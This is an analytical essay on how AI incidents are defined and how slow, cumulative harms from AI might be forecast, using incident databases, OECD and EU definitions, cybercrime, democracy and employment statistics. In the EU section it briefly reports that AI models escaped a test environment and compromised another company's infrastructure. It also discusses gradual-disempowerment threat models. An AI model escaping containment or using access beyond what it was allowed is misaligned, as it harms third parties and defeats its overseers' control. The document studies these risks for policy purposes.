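By that standard, Incident 348 is a borderline case. The study covered two months and logged recommendations that a researcher could trace to individual accounts, which supports calling it an incident. But its finding is a difference between groups, and under the guide, aggregate studies that report a pattern without identifying particular cases are issues. An editor classifying it from scratch would probably call it an issue. The record is still listed as an incident, but that isn't strong evidence either way, because the guide applies mainly to new and actively revised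 records and leaves any broad clean-up of old ones to separate projects.

### A disinformation campaign and a general decline

The same requirement distinguishes a particular disinformation campaign from a general decline in the quality of information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 585* concerns an alleged Russian campaign in Latin America. According to the US State Department, companies in Moscow had local writers compose stories, which AI chatbots then amplified on social media. The record lists the people and companies allegedly responsible and has a date, 26 October 2023.

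This case passes most of the five-question test easily. The operation was bounded, its operators are identifiable, and the chatbots had a specific role in it. Nobody has identified the developer of the AI system, but the guide allows for that. The evidence of harm is thinner. The record lists Ukraine, Latin American news media and the general public as harmed parties, but it describes what the operators did, not how many readers believed them. The guide requires deceptive content to be "tied to" political, reputational or other harm, and editors seem to accept a fairly loose connection.

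Suppose researchers find that people in many countries have become worse at telling true news from false, and that AI-generated articles are partly responsible. This harm could be much greater than that of the Latin American campaign, but it has no operator, first deployment or bounded audience, so it would normally count as an issue rather than an incident. Part of it could still qualify as an incident if a source traced it to a particular publisher. For example, Atherton's roundup includes a record about NewsBreak, which reportedly published AI-assisted articles with false information about local communities and services.

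"Issue" is an imperfect label for such a decline, because the guide's short definition covers harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected, and here the researchers would have detected harm that was already happening. A longer description elsewhere in the guide fits better, since it includes a "recurring concern" with no qualifying event. Under either definition, the category would include both a measured harm to millions of people and a laboratory demonstration that has never hurt anyone.

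### How much depends on journalists

A critic could object that these boundaries depend on how journalists present a story. An editor has grounds to record 40 fake videos as one incident if a newspaper describes them as one operation, but may create several incidents if local reporters write about the videos separately. The campaign rule itself refers to how the source presents the operation. Paeth and his co-authors acknowledged that journalists may merge incidents into larger narratives and leave out the details that separate records require.

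The editors reply most directly in a note on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 602*, which covers Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. They write that news coverage tends to merge events, such as bots generating posts, into transnational narratives, often without examining the specifics. They therefore use Incident 602 as a "catch-all" for such reports but record distinct events separately. These include a fake video of Ukraine's president yielding to Russia, deepfake recordings that allegedly influenced an election in Slovakia, and the Latin American campaign.

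Version 2 of the guide adds a rule that editors should never let a source's headline or rhetoric determine the boundary of an incident without independent review. This should help when a headline exaggerates, but it can't help much when the reports lack detail, because an editor working from public sources can't separate events that nobody has described separately.

Incident 602 is also hard to treat as a bounded episode. It is an "evolving archive" with no clear end, and three of its seven reports appeared in 2022, before its official date of 2 October 2023. Cases from Kosovo, by contrast, were split into many incidents. After seeing reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Airport videos that appeared to show diaspora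 voters supporting the politician Albin Kurti are recorded separately from similar videos of voters opposing him.

Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The reply to the objection is therefore adequate for an archive whose users want to find and learn from cases, but weaker for counting incidents or using the count to settle a forecast. The difference between 15 records from Kosovo and one catch-all record for Russia may reflect the available reporting more than the amount of harm.

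## The view that slow and cumulative harm belongs in the definition

The AI Incident Database accepts a benefits scandal that lasted for years, but not a general decline in the quality of information. The OECD chose wording that arguably has room for both. Its definition comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper that national delegations discussed over several drafts. An AI incident, on their account, is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harm must be of at least one of four kinds:

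- injury or other harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

### What the OECD's wording lets in

Perset and Aranda don't define "circumstance", but the word normally means a state of affairs, which can continue without anything new happening. Under the OECD's wording, for example, the continued operation of the facial recognition system at Palestinian checkpoints could itself be an incident if it violates people's rights. The AI Incident Database treats that system as an issue.

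The word "indirectly" covers cases in which an AI system leads to harm through someone else's decision. The word "development" covers harm that occurs before a system's release, for instance if a company infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Perset and Aranda's notes on the four kinds of harm also include effects that are hard to date. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, misinformation can count as a breach of fundamental rights, and some countries treat their electoral systems as critical infrastructure.

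The hiring gap among young workers fits the definition less well. An employer who hires fewer graduates usually hasn't broken any labour law, so the gap would have to count as harm to property, which includes financial harm, or to a community. The second is possible because Perset and Aranda use "community" for people who share a characteristic or activity as well as for people who live in the same place. The definition covers harms that develop slowly, but only if they are of a kind it lists.

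A serious AI incident involves death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms. Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, and that the harm from a serious incident can be prolonged. If faulty billing software overcharged two million households by €5 a month, each would lose only €60 a year, but the total would be €120 million, which could well count as serious harm to property.

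The highest level on the scale is an AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" with its own resources. Perset and Aranda adapted this definition from ones used by the United Nations and the Red Cross. The effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting, so a disaster could develop over a decade without happening on any particular day.

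### A wide definition applied to daily news

The website of the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor still used the 2024 wording in December 2026. But the monitor relies on news coverage, which favours sudden events. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related groups a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories.

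The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD chose this limit to capture the peak of media coverage, and acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up under a separate event. Another step groups entries with similar summaries, which may repair some of these splits. Even so, the monitor has no reliable way to identify circumstances, which the definition also covers. A harm that lasts for years could appear as dozens of incidents if journalists keep returning to it, or as none if they never cover it.

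### The EU's "serious incident"

The OECD and EU definitions developed together. Perset and Aranda drew on a draft of the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission now tries to align its incident reporting with the OECD's work. Under the Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list resembles the OECD's, but the Act omits the OECD's phrase "circumstance or series of events" and doesn't define "incident".

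The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and gives examples such as misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. This probably excludes the hiring gap, however serious it becomes, because software that does a junior analyst's work as well as its maker promised is performing as planned. The Commission published the draft for consultation in September 2025 and doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

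The Commission is more willing to count indirect causes. A case can pass its but-for test even when a person makes the final decision. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result and the patient receives the wrong treatment. In another, a recruitment system discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only the remaining applicants.

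The harm in the recruitment example could easily be slow and aggregate. The system might reject people for years, and most of them would never learn why. The Commission would still treat the harm as reportable, because a particular fault in a particular system caused it. For breaches of fundamental rights, the Commission would require significant interference on a large scale, so a single unfair rejection might not be enough.

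Other limits make the EU's definition narrower than the OECD's. The Commission would exclude harm caused by users' unexpected errors and would cover misuse only if it was reasonably foreseeable, whereas Perset and Aranda include misuse of any kind. The Act has a separate category, "widespread infringement", for unlawful conduct that harms collective interests in several member states. The Commission's examples of those interests include public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. But such conduct has to be reported only if it also qualifies as a serious incident.

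Companies have criticised many of the EU AI Act's terms as vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025). The reporting deadlines in *Article 73* are clear. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and an incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

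These deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of the harm, so nobody has to decide when the harm began. If an audit in March reveals that a recruitment system has discriminated for four years, the provider's 15 days start in March. This is a practical way to handle slow harm, but it only works if somebody notices the harm.

The reporting duty has hardly begun to operate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, kept the definition of a serious incident but postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, whose providers must report under Article 73. According to Data Protection Report (2026), obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 73 itself, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules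 that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet, so providers probably have little to report.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be. The incident was a sudden event at an identifiable company, so it gives little indication of how the office would handle a slow harm.

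### Small disruptions that add up to a catastrophe

The theoretical case for including slow harm comes from research on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause such an outcome. A "decisive" catastrophe is caused by an abrupt event, such as the actions of a superintelligent system. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative type to climate change, in which individually minor emissions have a major combined effect.

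1. Many different AI systems cause local disruptions, such as data breaches, job losses and convincing fake news.
2. Each disruption spreads through the institutions most closely connected to it.
3. Disruptions from different sources meet and make each other worse.
4. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so a new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to fade.
5. An event that a healthier society could have survived causes a collapse.

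Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has discouraged dissent. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, while people who no longer trust each other or their governments fail to restore order.

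In this scenario, a database limited to single events would contain some warnings, since particular breaches and fake videos would qualify as incidents. But a forecasting question with a threshold of 100 deaths might not resolve yes until the blackout. The recorded cause would then be a cyberattack, although on Kasirzadeh's account the attack was so destructive because of what had happened in the previous 15 years.

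### Losing influence without a failure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that would be even harder to record. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, for example, workers' pay has remained at about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI replaces most of that work, people will lose their income and much of their bargaining power.

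The second loss could occur through a change in where tax revenue comes from. A government that depends on taxing its citizens has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. States funded by oil have less need to, and Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to resemble these oil-funded states. The same state could also use AI for policing, so it would depend less on officers who might refuse an order.

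Kulveit and colleagues also argue that AI systems may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. A company that profits from misleading customers could do so on a larger scale. Parts of society also affect each other. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to spend on lobbying. If the state instead supported people who had lost their jobs, they would come to depend on it just as it needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could permanently lose influence over what happens to them and might eventually be unable to meet even their basic needs.

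This can happen even if each system does exactly what its user asked, without a sudden advance in AI or a system that seeks power. For a long time the results might look good, with rapid growth, less crime and more efficient public services. Nothing in this period would count as an incident under an event-only definition, because no system would have crashed or malfunctioned.

The OECD's definition might not cover much of this either. It requires actual harm of one of four listed kinds, and people who are getting richer while losing influence haven't clearly suffered any of them. Record-keepers could classify the early stages as a hazard, but to classify them as an incident, they would have to treat the loss of influence itself as a harm to communities or a violation of rights. Including slow harm therefore involves deciding which losses count as harm, as well as how long a harm can take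 to develop.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both scenarios underestimate resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes each problem worse but, in Jedlička's view, leave out feedback that would slow it. People organise, form political movements and fight over new technologies, so a gradual trend may branch, stop or reverse.

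This is a good reason to doubt that either scenario would unfold as smoothly as described, but Jedlička somewhat overstates how little attention the papers give to the problem. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, and conclude that competition between companies and states would make this difficult. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. The criticism also weakens the case for recording slow harm less than it weakens the forecasts of catastrophe, because people can resist a trend only if they know about it, and records could help them find out.

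Jedlička adds that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major disruption before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues give an economic version, in which firms stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. Suppose an accountancy firm closes its trainee programme for that reason and the AI system never works. The trainees have lost their training, but no AI system has replaced them. It's unclear whether even the word "indirectly" covers this case.

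### What a forecaster can do with a circumstance

A wide definition works well for learning from harm, because engineers and officials can study a pattern without agreeing on when it started, and can split a record that later turns out to be too broad. The OECD also intended its definitions to be flexible, so that each jurisdiction could decide which incidents to deal with and what makes them serious. The Commission's draft shows why a regulator might narrow them to serious incidents, since authorities could otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

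The same flexibility is a serious problem for forecasters. If the question is "Will there be an AI disaster, as the OECD defines it, before 2030?", a resolver who thinks AI-generated misinformation is already testing society's capacity to cope could resolve it yes on the day it opens, while another could wait until hospitals close. Both would be following the definition, because it has no numerical threshold and includes anything that "may" test that capacity.

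Cumulative harm is also hard to count. If 40 small incidents accumulate into a serious one, the total could be one, 40 or 41, and Perset and Aranda don't provide a rule for choosing. A circumstance that continues through 2027 and 2028 could be counted in either year or both. Forecasters could avoid these choices by predicting the number of entries in the OECD's monitor, but they would then be predicting news coverage and the behaviour of the monitor's software. The current rate is also uncertain, because the monitor's methodology page gives an average of about 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

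Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulated effects are too complex to track. She responds by proposing a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could eventually give forecasters something to predict. But she does not settle where the critical thresholds lie, and a forecasting question needs a threshold before it opens.

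### The cost of leaving slow harm out

Supporters of the wide definition can still argue that a narrow one distorts public priorities. If official records include car crashes and cyberattacks but not loss of work or trust, ministers may conclude that crashes and cyberattacks are the main problem. Kasirzadeh makes the related point that, in AI governance, separate groups deal with social harms and with catastrophic risks, so nobody may be watching how one develops into the other.

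Some evidence suggests that attention is uneven even under the wide definition. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports from its monitor into 14 themes and finds that some have gained a larger share of coverage over time while others have received comparatively less. However, a theme's share can fall because the harm has become rarer or because journalists have lost interest. The analysis also doesn't measure whether governments respond to what the monitor records.

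The argument about attention is a persuasive reason to measure slow harm somewhere. It is a weaker reason to call that harm an incident, since the OECD's monitor shows that a broad definition can still produce a list of news events. To detect a loss of human influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking quantities rather than listing incidents. Their examples include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, and the proportion of widely read or watched material created by humans.

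## The view that slow harm should be forecast as a trend

On the fourth view, which follows from Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion of tracking quantities, forecasters should leave gradual harm out of questions about incidents and predict a published statistic instead. For cybercrime, they would predict the total losses in an official report, and for jobs, an employment figure for a particular month. Nobody would have to decide when the harm began, who its victims were, or whether it was one incident or many.

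Cybercrime is one harm that suits this approach. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put its worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked files on computers around the world, cost at most about $10 billion. If AI made cybercrime 20% more costly, the extra damage would be about $100 billion a year. That equals the money threshold in LEAP's question about a single harm event, but it could come entirely from frauds and thefts that each fall far below the threshold.

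### Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI

In the same wave, LEAP's forecasters predicted the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI, which rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert forecasts were as follows.

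| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 24% |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 43% |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 52% |

The institute highlights the last gap. The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if progress is rapid, at $70 billion instead of $46 billion.

The $24 billion is the difference in predicted losses between faster and slower AI progress, not the total that AI will cost victims that year. Both scenarios include AI, and some of the $46 billion in the slow scenario would presumably come from frauds that used it. At most one of the scenarios will happen, so the FBI's figure for 2031 can show whether that scenario's forecast was accurate, but nobody will observe the total for the other.

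The past trend is another reason for caution. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would pass $85 billion in 2031. The slow forecast implies growth of about 14% a year and the rapid one about 22%. If the FBI reports $70 billion for 2031, many people will probably blame AI for a surge, even though losses will have grown more slowly than they did from 2022 to 2025.

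The FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI-related fraud, which covered 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about 4% of all reported losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI acknowledges the loss figure could be too low. A victim may never learn, for example, that the voice on the phone was synthetic. The figure could also overstate AI's effect, because some of the frauds might have worked without it.

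Changes in reporting could affect the total as much as changes in crime. Lukosiute and colleagues cite an estimate by the head of the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, that only 10% to 12% of American victims complained in 2016. If the share of losses that victims report rose from 10% to 15%, the FBI's total would rise by half without any additional crime, an increase almost as large as the gap between the two scenarios. Reporting has grown over the long term, from a few thousand complaints a month in IC3's early days to an average of a few thousand a day now.

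Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete to reveal a gradual increase due to AI. They recommend developing more specific indicators, such as how often AI-generated code appears in malware and how much criminals discuss AI tools in online forums. Their own estimate relies partly on surveys that ask a random sample of people or businesses whether they have been victims, which avoids the problem of unreported crime. A forecaster could use such a survey too:

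> What percentage of adults in a named national survey will say that they lost money to online fraud in 2030?

This still wouldn't isolate AI's contribution, but a government campaign that encouraged victims to contact the police wouldn't change the answer.

### Authoritarian governments in the largest economies

LEAP's second question asks how many of the world's ten largest economies the Democracy Index will classify as authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit publishes the index, which currently puts China and Russia in that category. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number to stay at about two through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that the number will be at least four, and a 5% chance that it will be at least five.

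A democracy can decline over many years without a coup or a cancelled election, so an incident question might never capture the change. The index gives forecasters a definite number to predict. An earlier Metaculus question, *What will be Ukraine's score in The Democracy Index in 2024?* (casens, 2022), worked the same way. Forecasters collectively predicted 5.52, and the question resolved at 4.9 in February 2025. Russia's full-scale invasion had begun two months before the question opened and may well have affected the score, but the resolver only had to look up the number.

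The people who compile the index still have to make the difficult judgements. casens notes that the index draws partly on expert judgement. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, measures democracy differently. It combines 154 indicators but deliberately gives no overall score, so a question based on its data would have to specify one aspect of democracy.

LEAP's count is also coarse. A government could restrict the press and weaken the courts without moving its country into the authoritarian category. The count could even rise without any democracy declining, if an authoritarian country's economy grew enough to enter the top ten and the question didn't fix the list in advance. A question about scores would detect smaller changes:

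> How many of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will have a lower Democracy Index score for 2030 than for 2026?

### What the employment data show

Job displacement has received much more study, partly because experts see it as a serious danger. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the probability of catastrophic outcomes from inequality and unemployment above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the risk.

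The 19% shortfall in young Americans' employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They followed the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models and divided them into five groups. With the 11% fall in the two most exposed groups and the 10% growth in the other three, the shortfall works out as

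1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19% of the employment that the exposed groups would have had if they had kept pace.

Two further comparisons make AI a more plausible cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no similar shortfall, so a general decline in those occupations can't easily explain the losses among young workers. Those losses were also concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people use it to complement their own work.

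Critics proposed other causes soon after the first version appeared in August 2025. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and by 17.8 points after the researchers adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

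Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation made much more difference, reducing the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8.0. This last estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 19-point loss to a small gain. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

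Government records give some support to the overall pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. Employment in this group fell by 12% over ten quarters, after statistical adjustments. Researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the UK, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

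Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a wider estimate, covering workers of all ages, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

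The size of this shortfall depends on the path. A path that started in 2010 would leave out the recession of 2008 and 2009, so it would probably be steeper and the shortfall larger. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Their method also has no comparison group like the less exposed young workers in the ADP study, so it provides weaker evidence about AI in particular.

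The evidence from job advertisements is more mixed. According to Irwin and Brown, the Burning Glass report found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. But the University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) describes an analysis of 155 million postings that found no sign of AI reducing demand for labour. Entry-level jobs made up 12.6% of all postings in 2025, the highest share in eight years apart from the hiring surge after the pandemic.

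These results don't necessarily conflict, because one covers industries that use AI heavily and the other covers the whole economy. Job postings may also be a poor guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to advertise more jobs that they are less serious about filling. If so, AI could increase job postings while reducing hiring.

### Why "jobs lost to AI" won't resolve

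Suppose forecasters have to predict how many American jobs AI will have eliminated by the end of 2028. A resolver using today's evidence might answer as many as 1.5 million based on the Burning Glass report, or close to zero based on the Maryland analysis. The ADP study gives a percentage for one age group and explicitly doesn't attribute it to AI.

More data might not settle the matter, as the adjustment for education shows. Young people in exposed occupations are more likely to have degrees. If employers are hiring fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, adjusting for education correctly removes a false effect. But if AI is taking over work that graduates used to do, the same adjustment removes part of a real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept both possibilities. A resolver would have to choose between them, and that choice could change the number of jobs "lost to AI" by half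 or more.

A question about employment avoids this choice. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where Brynjolfsson is director, plans to update the study's main results every month on a public Canaries Dashboard, so a forecaster could ask:

> In June 2028, by what percentage will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations fall short of the level needed to keep pace with less exposed occupations, according to the Canaries Dashboard's first figure for that month?

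The criteria would need to set November 2022 as the starting point, define the exposed group as the two most exposed fifths of occupations, and cover what happens if the lab stops publishing the figure. Two economists could then agree on how the question resolved, even if one thought AI caused the whole gap and the other thought it caused none of it.

### Measuring the quality of information

Information quality has no obvious measure comparable to a payroll count for employment. The most direct indicator of AI's presence is the share of new web articles, songs or videos that AI generates, which is close to one of Kulveit and colleagues' suggestions. But this share measures what people upload, not what anyone reads or believes. A million unread pages would affect it far more than one fake video with ten million viewers. It also doesn't distinguish an accurate AI-written football report from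 an invented quotation.

AI-generated text is difficult to count. Researchers would have to rely on publishers' disclosures or on detection software, and text from newer models may be harder to detect, so the measured share could fall while the real share rose. Researchers would also need a rule for whether to count an article that a journalist drafted and an AI system rewrote.

Surveys of trust are easier to run, since pollsters can ask the same question every year, but trust can change in either direction when information gets worse. If false articles become more common and readers notice, their trust in the news should fall, and their caution may protect them. If they don't notice, their trust could remain high while they believe more false claims. A political scandal or a newspaper's own mistakes could also reduce trust without AI being involved.

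A better indicator would test whether people can tell what is true. Researchers could show a representative sample of adults a mixture of true and false news stories each year and record how many they classify correctly. This would come closest to measuring the general decline that the AI Incident Database would file as an issue. A possible question is:

> In a named annual test of 20 recent news stories, half of them false, will the average share that US adults classify correctly be at least five percentage points lower in 2030 than in 2027?

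With 2,000 participants each year, sampling error would be much smaller than five points. The larger danger is that the 2030 stories would be harder to judge. The organisers could reduce this danger by publishing fixed rules for choosing stories, but they couldn't reuse the 2027 stories without giving an advantage to people who remembered them. The test would also miss problems such as a town no longer having a reporter at council meetings, because it only measures how well people judge stories that were written.

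Someone would also have to run the test from 2027 to 2030. Forecasters can write an incident question in an afternoon and rely on journalists to report the event, but a trend question needs an institution to keep measuring the same thing in the same way.

### Movement for other reasons

The most common complaint about indicators is that they move for reasons unrelated to AI. A recession could reduce young people's employment, and a new reporting website could increase the FBI's total, so treating every change as harm from AI would often be wrong.

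A comparison group can remove some of this noise. A recession that affected young workers in all occupations equally would leave the ADP shortfall unchanged, even if it greatly reduced their total employment. So the shortfall is a much better indicator of AI's possible effects than the youth unemployment rate, but it still responds to anything else that affects exposed occupations in particular.

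Supporters of the trend view can also reply that the cause doesn't always matter. A government planning support for unemployed graduates needs to know how many there will be, whether AI or interest rates put them out of work. The reply is strong in that case but poor when a government is deciding whether to restrict AI, because without knowing the cause it could easily restrict the wrong thing.

LEAP's scenarios partly reconnect the statistic with AI. The institute asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress to learn how much difference experts expect AI to make. But a resolver can't fully score those expectations, because at most one scenario can occur. Progress could also fall between the two descriptions, which would make it unclear which forecast to score.

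### Changing definitions

The people who produce a statistic can also change it. The November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported a headline 16% relative decline in young workers' employment, after adjusting for changes at individual firms. An earlier version reported 13%, and the August 2026 version, which switched to a simpler comparison, reported 19%.

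On the new measure, the decline grew by four points in about a year, from 15% to 19%. A reader who compared the headlines would conclude that it had grown by six. The study changed measures openly and for sensible reasons, since the simpler measure requires fewer modelling choices. But a question about "the study's headline figure" would have resolved on a different measure from the one forecasters had in mind.

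Forecasts of white-collar employment have a similar problem. In February 2026, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist was using a "white-collar core" of sectors whose employment had fallen 1.9% since its November 2022 peak, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). The institute's November report measured its decline from April 2023. A forecast that refers only to "white-collar jobs" could be about either series.

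Question writers can deal with much of this in the resolution criteria by naming the exact series, specifying that the first published figure counts rather than a later revision, and choosing a source to use if the original changes. If no suitable replacement exists, the resolver can annul the question rather than treat the old and new figures as measures of the same thing.

### Harm that the indicator misses

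A more serious problem is that a question can resolve perfectly and still miss the harm. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment in the occupations that used AI most, but real wage growth there was 6.7% lower after 2023. The lowest-paid workers fared worst. If they are right, a forecast of employment alone would have missed most of the damage.

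Brynjolfsson and colleagues found roughly the opposite, with a gap in young workers' employment but little sign that base pay had adjusted. The two studies measure AI use differently and cover different groups, so both could be partly right. An indicator can also exaggerate a harm. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that standard statistics can miss some of the jobs that new technologies create, so a forecaster might see the old jobs disappear but not all the new ones appear.

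The natural response is to forecast several indicators, such as employment, wages and hiring, for both young and experienced workers. Forecasters would need to choose the indicators in advance, because with enough statistics to pick from, somebody could always find one that had got worse.

Choosing a measure in advance is difficult when nobody knows where the harm will appear. A forecaster who chose in November 2022 to follow only total employment, or total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, could have predicted it accurately for more than three years without noticing that young workers in exposed occupations were falling behind. By June 2026, the first measure had risen by about 6% in the ADP sample and the second by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affected either figure.

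## When separate harms add up to one event

Forecasters who ask about incidents rather than indicators have to decide which harms to add together. Fifty deaths in 50 towns could count as one event, 50 events or part of a trend.

Question writers don't always say whether the harm must come from a single event or can add up over time. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable agentic human deaths* is about whether more than a year will pass between the 100th death from "agentic" AI and an event that kills a billion people. Its creator had not yet decided how to list and agree on the deaths. A commenter asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would count, or whether an AI system would have to blow up an office building.

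### Why a looser rule favours yes

Suppose an aggregation rule has sorted individual harms into groups, one for each event. The size of an event is the sum of the harms in its group:

S(G) = the sum of hᵢ over every harm i in group G

where hᵢ is the number of deaths, or the amount of damage, from harm i. A question with threshold T resolves yes if any group reaches T, so only the largest group matters:

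yes if max S(G) ≥ T

Now take a looser rule that merges two of the groups, A and B. The merged event has size S(A) + S(B). Neither number can be negative, so the merged event is at least as large as the larger of the two, and the other groups stay as they were. Merging can therefore raise the largest total or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Every outcome that resolves yes under the strict rule also resolves yes under the looser one, which means that

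P(yes under the looser rule) ≥ P(yes under the strict rule)

Counting scattered deaths can change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster sees a 5% chance of a sudden AI disaster that kills at least 50 people and, independently, a 30% chance that one AI system will kill at least 50 people in scattered cases. If only sudden disasters count, the forecast should be 5%. If the scattered deaths count too, it should be 1 − 0.95 × 0.70, or 33.5%. The experts' 62% forecast on LEAP's question about 50 deaths could cover only sudden disasters or include scattered deaths as well.

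The result depends on harms never being negative. If a question's total were the deaths driverless cars cause minus the lives they save, adding a safe fleet to a dangerous one could reduce the total.

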